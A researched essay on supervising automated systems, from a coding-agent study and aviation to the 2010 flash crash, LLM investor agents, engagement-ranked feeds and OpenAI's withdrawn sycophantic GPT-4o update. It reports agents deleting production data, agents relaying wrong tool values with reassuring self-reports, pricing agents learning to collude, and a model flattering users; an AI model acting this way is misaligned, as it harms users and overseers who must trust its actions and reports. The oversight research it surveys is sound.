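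Participants fixed 28% of the silent errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, so scrutiny did not simply decline with repetition. In between, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had performed. One participant said that the results made him suspect a trap, so he checked more thoroughly. Practice with the software may also have helped, but the experiment had no group without feedback, so the two explanations can't be separated.

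Scrutiny may also have declined over a shorter span. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the 1993 finding that people monitor poorly when a machine seems consistently reliable. But those eleven cases came from only six people, and overall, participants did about as well on silent errors before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

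It is hard to say whether people would do better or worse outside the laboratory. The agent's first version was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than they would with a good agent. But nothing serious depended on the code, and at least one participant said he would have checked more if something had.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used agents did no better than those who rarely did. Bainbridge's argument implies that developers will lose some of their programming skill if agents write most of their code. If that happens, they may become worse at supervising. Testing this would require following the same developers for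 months or years.

The experiment is mainly evidence about automation bias, because participants accepted code that looked right and nothing surprised them. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS are better evidence of automation surprise among agent users, since both owners discovered what the agent had done only after the data was gone. Those are individual cases, so they do not show how often supervisors lose track of an agent.

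In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom used agents daily, about how they supervise agents at work. The developers restricted the agent before giving it a task, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Pilots do much the same when they set up the flight computer, brief an approach and monitor it. All the developers used agents regularly, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other users may take fewer precautions.

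Even these experienced developers took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests can miss silent errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient oversight and accept that it will be imperfect. That can be sensible for a small internal tool, but the same shortcut is riskier when the code handles payments.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the strongest claim about such oversight, that current agents damage the abilities people need to supervise them. Their position paper relies on other people's research. They argue that users who must repeatedly approve an agent's requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them. They recommend adding pauses at important steps, rotating supervisors, and training people to recognise when they are tired. These remedies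 are plausible, but the paper does not test them on people supervising agents.

A high approval rate for an agent's requests would be poor evidence of user fatigue. Suppose 1 in 100 requests is harmful. A user who reads everything and rejects only the harmful one approves 99%, and a user who always clicks "yes" approves 100%. The share of harmful requests that users reject would be more informative. Developers could measure it by occasionally inserting a harmful request that the agent would not carry out even if the user approved it, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

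Inserting harmful requests as tests might also improve supervision. Sellen and Horvitz note that airlines routinely simulate faults in pilot training, so that pilots practise diagnosing a problem as well as flying by hand. The higher success rate after feedback in the coding experiment is a reason to try this with developers. The requests would need to vary, because people who learn to recognise a standard test may look only for that.

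### How agent users differ from pilots

Pilots have to qualify for each type of aircraft, and an airliner's autopilot has a fixed set of modes that they can study. However, many people use agents without any training in supervising them, and there is no list of everything an agent might do. Gan and Gan point out that the European Union's AI Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems but does not specify how those people should stay competent when AI does the routine work.

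Older industries require operators to keep their skills in practice. In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months, or otherwise complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. A software company could require its reviewers to find errors without an agent's help a few times a month. How much practice reviewers would need is unknown and can't be inferred from the requirements for pilots and reactor operators.

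Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a company might neglect such practice. In one numerical example, an automatic checker helps staff find errors, and a better checker raises the share found from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But staff skill then adds less, so the company stops paying for routine practice. When the better checker first fails, staff find only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at a company with the worse checker. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and do not describe any real company, but they show that even managers who foresee the loss of skill can reasonably neglect practice to save money.

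Agent users usually have more time than pilots. The Lion Air crew had about twelve minutes, with alarms sounding, while a developer can often leave code until the next morning. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time probably went to repairing the code after they found the error. But more time helps only before the agent's work takes effect, and the PocketOS deletion was over within seconds.

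Unlike an autopilot, an agent can also explain its actions in plain language when a supervisor asks. But that explanation is no more reliable than the agent's other reports. Some participants asked the coding agent to check its own work, but got another reassuring message rather than an independent judgement. Woods also reports a study in which an AI system's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine. An explanation is more useful if it points to something the supervisor can verify, such as a log entry or a failed test.

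Woods recommends diagrams that show what the automation will do next, both for cockpits and for software agents. An autopilot follows rules, so software can predict its next mode change fairly reliably. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a written plan, and Mitchell and colleagues note that developers often treat it as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. The model can depart from the plan at any step, for example after an error message. Better displays are therefore likely to help agent users less than they help pilots, as the break view predicts.

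Engineers can recover some of that benefit by making the plan binding. The software around the agent can compare each tool call with the approved plan and stop the agent when a call does not match. If a repair plan lists reading two logs and restarting one server, a person would see a request to delete a storage volume as an obvious exception. This works best for short, predictable jobs. An agent that must search for the cause of a fault can't list its steps beforehand, and would stop so often that its user might begin approving everything.

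### Agents in the pilot's position

An agent also supervises automation of its own, because it acts through tools that can fail and has to notice when they do, much as a pilot has to notice a faulty instrument. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six language models in this role. The 1,920 runs covered 24 tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel booking service and a trading account.

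In most runs, Kraishan introduced one fault. Three types of fault produced an explicit error message: a tool took too long to respond, was no longer available, or rejected a request because the name of an input had changed. In the fourth type, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another language model, which did not know where the faults were, judged from each agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgements agreed with a person's in 86% of the cases that both assessed.

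| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a run without a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the faults with an error message and 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the cases where nothing was wrong, so some of their correct reports may have been luck. If they make such chance reports at the same rate when something is wrong, they really noticed about 88% of the faults with a message and 44% of the wrong values.

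Two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, because a model's output varies from run to run. Against that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced the agents' success. Wrong values had little effect on the final state, partly because agents often read a value only to report it to the user. For example, the travel booking would be correct, but the user would be told the wrong price. An agent that passes on such a value hides another system's fault, as automation did in the aviation events that Rayo and colleagues examined.

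Kraishan's experiment also casts doubt on two obvious remedies. Reasoning models, which produce intermediate text before they answer, detected 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action more often but did not recover more often, though the comparison covers only three pairs of models. Telling agents to check after every call whether the result was as expected did not help either, but Kraishan tried only one such instruction, on one pair.

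All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may notice more faults. The judge saw only the agents' messages, so it would count a fault as missed if an agent responded to it without mentioning it. The large gap between faults with and without an error message is less likely to depend on these details. The human participants showed a similar gap between visible and silent errors, though the reasons may differ.

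A more dependable remedy is to check values before they reach the model. Ordinary code can reject a fuel reading that exceeds the tank's capacity, or compare a price from two sources. Boeing made a similar change to MCAS after the accidents, so the software now compares both angle sensors and does not activate if they differ too much. This remedy transfers well because it does not depend on whether a hand-written rule or a language model uses the value. But it needs a second source or a known range, and many things an agent reads, such as a colleague's email, have neither.

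Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, propose borrowing more widely from practices developed for human operators. They look for equivalents in agents of twelve common causes of human error. For example, they match fatigue with having more text than the model can process, distraction with input that draws it away from its rules, and pressure with favouring speed over accuracy. They present no experiment, so the list is best read as suggestions about where to look for causes of error in agents.

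Some of these pairs share a name and a symptom but have different causes and remedies. A tired pilot and an agent with too much text to process can both forget something important. The pilot needs sleep, which limits on working hours provide. The agent needs a shorter text, which the software can supply at once, but the shortened version may leave out a safety instruction.

Bellay and colleagues have a stronger argument for what safety engineers call the system approach, which assumes that operators will make mistakes and focuses on their equipment and procedures. For agents, they suggest tools that accept only a narrow range of commands, a record of the reasons for each action, and a second agent to review the first one's plans.

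Airliners have a second pilot for a similar reason, but two copies of one model do not review independently. If each misses 41% of wrong values and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 17%. If they tend to miss the same ones, the figure could be close to 41%. A company that adds a reviewing agent should therefore plant faults and test how many the two agents miss together.

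## Cascades among automated systems, from the 2010 flash crash to markets of agents

Agents can also make one another's errors worse. If two of them trade in the same market, each one's orders change the prices the other responds to. These reactions can build into a cascade even when every program works as intended. The flash crash of May 6, 2010 is the best-documented case, but researchers still disagree about its cause, and the lesson for agents depends partly on which explanation is right.

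### May 6, 2010

Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the market was already under stress from the European debt crisis. Events centred on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was worth about $50,000. By 2:30 p.m., waiting buy orders for the E-Mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

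At 2:32 on May 6, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, but that time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

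High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very often and hold little, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Trading volume rose, so the selling program sold faster.

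Much of the new volume came from fast traders trading the same contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, and the waiting buy orders shrank to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The software does this when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would move the E-Mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set the reopening price. The price steadied and soon rose, although the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

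Trouble then began in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading after a sudden price move so that staff could check the data. Each pause was sensible, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some orders to sell at any price could be matched only with "stub quotes", token offers that market makers posted far from the real price because the rules required them to quote something. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. By 3:00, most prices were back to normal. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

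### Disagreement about the cause

The regulators' staff blamed a large sale, carried out without regard to price, in a market already short of buyers. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined what the fast traders did, using records of every E-Mini trade that day and on the three days before. It classified more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. These traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days. They and the slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, so the two groups could not have absorbed the 75,000-contract sale.

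Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the link between price changes and the fast traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as before it, although the slower intermediaries' behaviour changed. An engineer who had tested one of the fast programs on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong with it. All four economists had worked for one of the regulators, the CFTC, as employees or contractors. An early version of their analysis went into the regulators' account, so the agreement between the two accounts is not independent confirmation.

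CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the blame placed on the seller. In its response, quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the orders legitimate and said more than half of them went through while the market was rising. The staff's own figures support this. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 (2,700 a minute), then about 40,000 while prices recovered over the next six minutes (nearly 7,000 a minute). The 35,000 contracts were also less than half of the net selling by long-term investors in those 13 minutes.

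CME Group had an interest in defending a customer and its own market. Its argument does not show that the seller was blameless, because selling that is harmless once buyers have returned may still do a lot of harm while they are leaving. But the figures do show that the program's speed alone could not have caused the crash.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer a different explanation in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. They think arbitrage broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller to buyers elsewhere by buying in the seller's market and reselling in others (Menkveld 2017). Without them, the seller has only the local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices for the same shares drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their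 evidence suggestive. If they are right, sellers should watch for price gaps between markets as well as for falling prices.

The US government later accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means misleading others by placing orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, studied the waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no relation to later price movements, so they consider it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. Their results fit the explanation that the regulators' staff gave.

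They also noticed that, around the start of the crash, reports of trades in a large index fund began to arrive later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. The five-second pause had occurred shortly before, so the label, the pause or both may have brought buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main cause. Still, the most famous success of an automatic stop is a single event, and the stop may not have caused the recovery.

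These accounts differ more about what started the crash than about how it spread. In all of them, except perhaps the spoofing charge, programs followed rules that made sense in normal conditions, and the fall became severe when too few buyers were willing or able to step in.

### The feedback loop in numbers

An invented example shows how a rule based on volume can be harmless in one market and dangerous in another. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands each minute for unrelated reasons, and a program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells adds k contracts to the volume, counting the sale itself and every resale by fast traders. Its sales in minute t are then

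s(t) = 0.09 × V(t − 1), where V(t) = 10,000 + k × s(t).

If investors who want to keep the contracts will buy at most 2,000 a minute, the results are as follows.

| Minute | Program's sales if k = 5 | Program's sales if k = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 1,305 | 2,115 |
| 3 | 1,487 | 3,755 |
| 4 | 1,569 | 5,970 |
| 5 | 1,606 | 8,959 |

With five contracts of volume per sale, the program's selling levels off at about 1,640 contracts a minute, which the buyers can absorb. With fifteen, it exceeds what they can absorb in the second minute and keeps accelerating. Selling levels off only if k, the volume per sale, is below 1/0.09, or about 11. The program is the same in both columns, and its owner cannot determine k from the code because k depends on how everyone else trades.

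Either a limit of 2,000 sales a minute or a minimum price would break this loop. A five-second pause would hardly affect it, since the program would still count most of the previous minute's volume. In the real crash, the program sold faster after the pause. If the pause helped, it did so by giving buyers time to return, as CME Group (2010) also argued.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general explanation for such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly coupled they are. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to wait or make substitutions. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually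 have an accident in which several small failures combine, however careful its staff are. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He also thought that adding safety devices could make matters worse by increasing complexity.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so operators thought it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling.

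Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, objected that this accident had a known and fixable cause. In 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at another American plant, Davis-Besse, and operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the accident. On this reading, the accident resulted from a failure to pass on a warning, which a better-run organisation could have avoided. Critics also say that complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so people can apply the label to almost any accident after the fact.

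The flash crash partly supports each side. Two of its causes were fixable without any theory of complex systems. The mutual fund company already had a safer way to sell, and regulators could forbid stub quotes, as the SEC did in November 2010. But the firms' automatic pauses fit Perrow's account well. Each firm's safety device worked, but no single firm could see that its competitors' devices would trip at the same moment.

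Perrow's theory is therefore more useful for finding risks than for deciding which ones to accept. The Foundation for American Innovation called the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face a normal accident, but that left open whether anyone had known about the weaknesses beforehand. A company that runs many agents can reduce surprises by fixing known faults, and can loosen the coupling by adding delays and spare capacity, without having to predict every interaction.

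### Thirty investors and one fund

Would language-model agents set off one another in the same way? Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina* (2026), a working paper in the European Central Bank's series, put AI agents into a simple model of a run on an investment fund. Fifty investors hold one share each, and thirty of them must decide at the same time whether to redeem, which means taking their money out early. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so staying pays less as more people redeem. If W others redeem, staying pays

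2 × θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1.

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody else redeems and only 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. The break-even point is 20 redemptions, so the right choice depends on how many others each investor expects to redeem. Expectations matter in this way for every θ between 0.5 and 0.77. Everyone should redeem below that range and stay above it.

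Anand and colleagues compared two kinds of agents. Q-learning agents are simple programs that learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of each action's reward and usually choosing the action with the higher estimate. The researchers trained these agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The language-model agents were thirty separate calls to DeepSeek's R1 model, each with the same written description of the game and the model's randomness setting at zero. The researchers ran the whole set three times.

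| What investors face | Q-learning agents | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | All make the same choice outside the uncertain range but split within it |
| The fund may also default | All tend to redeem even when staying is clearly better, up to about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each sees only a noisy private estimate of θ | Redeem too often when estimates are imprecise, but not all together | Switch close to the point that theory predicts |

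In the version with default, the fund pays its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff is unchanged. The Q-learning agents did badly because each new result moves their estimate a tenth of the way toward that result. Suppose an agent values staying at 1.6 when θ is 0.8. Five defaults in a row reduce this to 0.94, which is below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The agent then mostly redeems, so it rarely gets the results that would correct its estimate. When many agents learn this way, they all end up redeeming from a sound fund. This is the closest parallel in the experiment to programs that withdraw together.

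The language-model agents split for a different reason. Another language model read the reasoning text that each agent produced before its answer at θ = 0.55. The other investors stayed in some of these texts, redeemed in others, and were equally likely to do either in still others. Tiny numerical differences between calls apparently tipped the same model towards different lines of reasoning. The reasoning text may not show what led to each answer, but the decisions were split either way. That split would make the size of a withdrawal hard for a regulator to predict.

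The language-model agents became more consistent when they received noisy private estimates. In their reasoning texts, they all used the same rule, that investors redeem when their own estimate is below some threshold. At θ = 0.55, 16 agents redeemed and 14 stayed, which Anand and colleagues attribute to differences in the estimates they had received. So a market of such agents might become more or less predictable when a company changes what information it publishes, even if the agents themselves don't change.

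Unlike the Q-learning agents, the language-model agents in the experiment did not all abandon a sound fund after a few bad outcomes, which is reassuring about one route to a cascade. The experiment provides little evidence about the route that mattered in 2010, because each language-model agent made a single decision without seeing what the others had done. No agent's sale could change the next agent's input, so the volume loop in the invented example could not have started.

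### Agents that share a model

Thirty copies of one model disagreed in the uncertain range but were unanimous outside it, and changes to the prompt could shift the whole group's choices. The disagreement therefore seems to be only limited evidence against the worry that shared models make agents act alike. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of money and funds and described the same payoffs abstractly, fewer agents chose the action equivalent to redeeming. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious about financial risk, and they cite separate research that found such an effect. If they are right, the model applies the same caution for every investor who uses it.

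An agent's average behaviour does not reveal this danger. Suppose each of thirty agents has a 40% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, the chance that 25 or more sell on the same day is about 1 in 700,000. If they all depend on one shared reading of the news, the chance is 40%. Someone who tested a single agent would see it sell on 40% of days in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, developers would have to test many copies on the same input, and on inputs that share a mistake.

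A false news report could produce such a shared mistake. According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices crashed briefly in 2013 after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false alert about explosions at the White House. Language-model agents read far more text than older trading programs did, and copies of one model are likely to misread the same text in similar ways. A company might reduce this risk by using different models, but models trained on mostly the same text may still share many errors.

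Other experiments let agents respond to one another over time. Anand and colleagues describe work by Fish and colleagues (2024), in which language-model agents set prices over many rounds and learned to collude, keeping prices above the competitive level. The result shows that agents can come to act together without instructions to do so, although it involved sustained high prices rather than a crash. Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language-model traders follow different strategies, such as buying undervalued shares or following trends. This market is better suited to studying feedback than the fund experiment, because each trade changes the price that the next trader sees.

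Simulations still leave out much of what made the 2010 crash dangerous. In the fund experiment, each agent's prompt stated the exact payoffs, while real investors have to estimate them from reports that may be wrong or late. Every agent used the same model, and Anand and colleagues list mixed groups and repeated interaction as future work. A live market also includes pension funds, simple scripts, and people who may panic or be away from their desks. The value of k in the volume example depends on all of these participants.

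Researchers know that real crashes happened, but they cannot rerun May 6 without the large sale, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that outsiders do not have the specifications of the trading programs involved. The best evidence would probably come from exchanges, which could replay recorded market days with new agents added. But the recorded traders would not react to the new agents, so a replay could miss the feedback that causes a cascade.

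### Pauses on an exchange and elsewhere

The market-wide circuit breakers did not stop trading on May 6, 2010, because prices did not fall far enough to trigger them. The SEC and the exchanges soon introduced a breaker for individual shares, which paused trading for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. They later added price bands, which SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* describes as preventing trades too far above or below the average price of the last five minutes. Unlike a pause, which only gives people time to react to a one-cent trade, a band prevents the trade. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide breakers halted US share trading for 15 minutes on four days.

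A badly designed circuit breaker can speed up a market fall. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. The authorities then suspended the rule. If investors' agents can read the rules, they may also sell early, and probably faster than people would. The break view predicts this adaptation, but the experiments described here did not test it.

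Anand and colleagues recommend circuit breakers because they work the same way whatever kind of AI is trading. They also want regulators to collect data on the kinds of AI that investors use. This is sensible, because a supervisor who knows that most funds rely on one model can at least test how that model responds to a false report.

An exchange has an operator who can halt all trading at once, and a price that the operator can watch. Waiting is fairly safe, since a delayed order can usually go through five seconds later, and an auction provides a fair way to restart. Many of the jobs people give to agents have none of these features.

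Suppose ten warehouses each need 100 boxes of paper a week, and each uses an agent to order them. The supplier has only 800 boxes a week, so it fills 80% of every order. Each agent then orders 125 boxes to receive 100. Total orders rise to 1,250, the supplier can fill only 64% of each, and the agents respond by ordering 156 boxes. Orders grow by a quarter each week, although nobody needs more paper, and the supplier may build a new factory to meet them. Human buyers have long done the same during shortages. There is no market price to trigger a circuit breaker, and each manager sees only their own agent's order, which looks reasonable.

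In this case the supplier could act as the exchange by limiting each customer to its usual amount. With many suppliers, nobody would be in that position. The company that provides the agents' model could slow them all down at once, but that would also interrupt unrelated work, perhaps including a hospital's. Stopping an agent partway through a job can also do harm. An agent that has cancelled a traveller's old flight but not yet booked the new one should complete the booking before it pauses. Developers who want to be able to stop agents safely therefore have to decide in advance, for each kind of job, at which steps an agent can wait and who may restart it.

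## Systems that optimise a stand-in for what people want, from feeds to assistants

A circuit breaker needs a sign of trouble to trigger it, such as a falling price. When a system optimises a proxy objective, such as clicks, viewing time or star ratings, the number its owner watches can keep rising while people get less of what they want, so nobody thinks to stop the system. Companies use these proxies because they can't directly measure whether a post was worth somebody's time.

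### How clicks can mislead

In this invented example, a feed has room for three of six posts.

| Post | Clicks per 100 viewers | Viewers per 100 who, on reflection, want more like it |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour about a politician | 12 | 20 |
| Celebrity quiz | 10 | 35 |
| Friend's wedding photos | 9 | 80 |
| New bus timetable | 4 | 60 |
| Council budget explained | 3 | 55 |
| Blurry photo of a lunch | 1 | 15 |

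Ranking by clicks puts the rumour, the quiz and the wedding photos in the feed, which gets 31 clicks per 100 viewers. On average, 45 in 100 viewers want more posts like these. Ranking by what viewers want would replace the rumour and the quiz with the timetable and the budget. The average would rise to 65 in 100, but clicks would fall to 16 per 100 viewers.

The average for all six posts is 44, so ranking by clicks is only slightly better than choosing at random. It correctly leaves out the lunch post and includes the wedding post. But it wrongly ranks the political rumour above the budget post, because the rumour draws four times as many clicks even though far fewer people want it. A proxy can therefore work tolerably overall but badly in one category.

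### What feeds optimise and what users value

Critics of social media often treat three separate claims as one: that feeds optimise engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and viewing time; that users get less of what they value as a result; and that society suffers. The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third.

Feeds clearly optimise engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler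 and colleagues, 2026), the median post in the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological one. The algorithm may have caused some of that gap itself, since posts it shows to more people have more chances to collect likes.

To find out what users valued, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets the algorithm ranked highest and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

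Users rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. These ratings support the claim that engagement ranking gives users less of what they value, but only for political tweets. The political tweets the algorithm chose also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 SD.

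The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they judged every tweet in a survey, whereas people normally scroll past many. A survey answer is also a proxy, because it may reflect what people would like to want more than what is good for them.

### Whether feeds harm society

The evidence on social harm is mixed. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. One of their papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), reports that users given a chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both.

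The researchers found no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same project, on posts from like-minded sources and on reshared posts, also found no effect on people's opinions. A commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), says the results show the limits of changing feeds to make people less polarised.

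These null results do not prove that feeds are harmless. The effects of less incivility and more untrustworthy content may have cancelled out. Milli and colleagues also point out that such an experiment misses any effect the algorithm has on what people post, since those posts would reach users with either kind of feed.

Gauthier and colleagues tested another explanation, that switching an algorithm off doesn't undo the effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Users who were switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their views on policy and current news, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological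 feed.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who switched it on had begun to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed still shows posts from accounts a user follows. This may explain the difference, but the people who had chosen each feed may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Neither switch affected polarisation, party identification or wellbeing.

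This result is hard to call a failure of a proxy objective, because a move towards one party's positions is not in itself a harm, and the algorithm may reflect the preferences of X's owner as well as the pursuit of engagement. But the experiment does suggest that a feed can have effects that persist after people stop using it.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The users installed a browser extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down in some people's feeds for a week and added more of them to others'.

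An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports the results on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of rising hostility between American parties. They asked the final questions a day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

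This is good evidence that hostile posts affect feelings, but the experiment did not test whether optimising for engagement promotes them. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than other posts. Milli and colleagues, however, did find more hostility towards political opponents in Twitter's engagement-based feed. There is thus some evidence that optimising for engagement promotes hostile posts, and some that hostile posts lead to colder feelings, but none of these experiments tested both steps together.

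These studies establish only that optimising a proxy raises the proxy and, in some categories, gives people things they say they do not want. Whether feeds polarise whole societies remains contested, so the record of social media is no basis for certainty that assistants will.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a language model used in its assistant ChatGPT. The update had made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

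OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score their responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them.

In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the ratings were only part of the cause. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

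Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main reward signal and 5 in user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the candid reply earns 8 − 3w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so the flattering reply wins once w exceeds one third. If w starts at zero, two changes that each add 0.2 would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would make training favour flattery.

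OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem, and none was specifically for sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Asking users whether they like a model is a poor way to check whether training has taught it to flatter them, because flattery makes them more likely to say yes.

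OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

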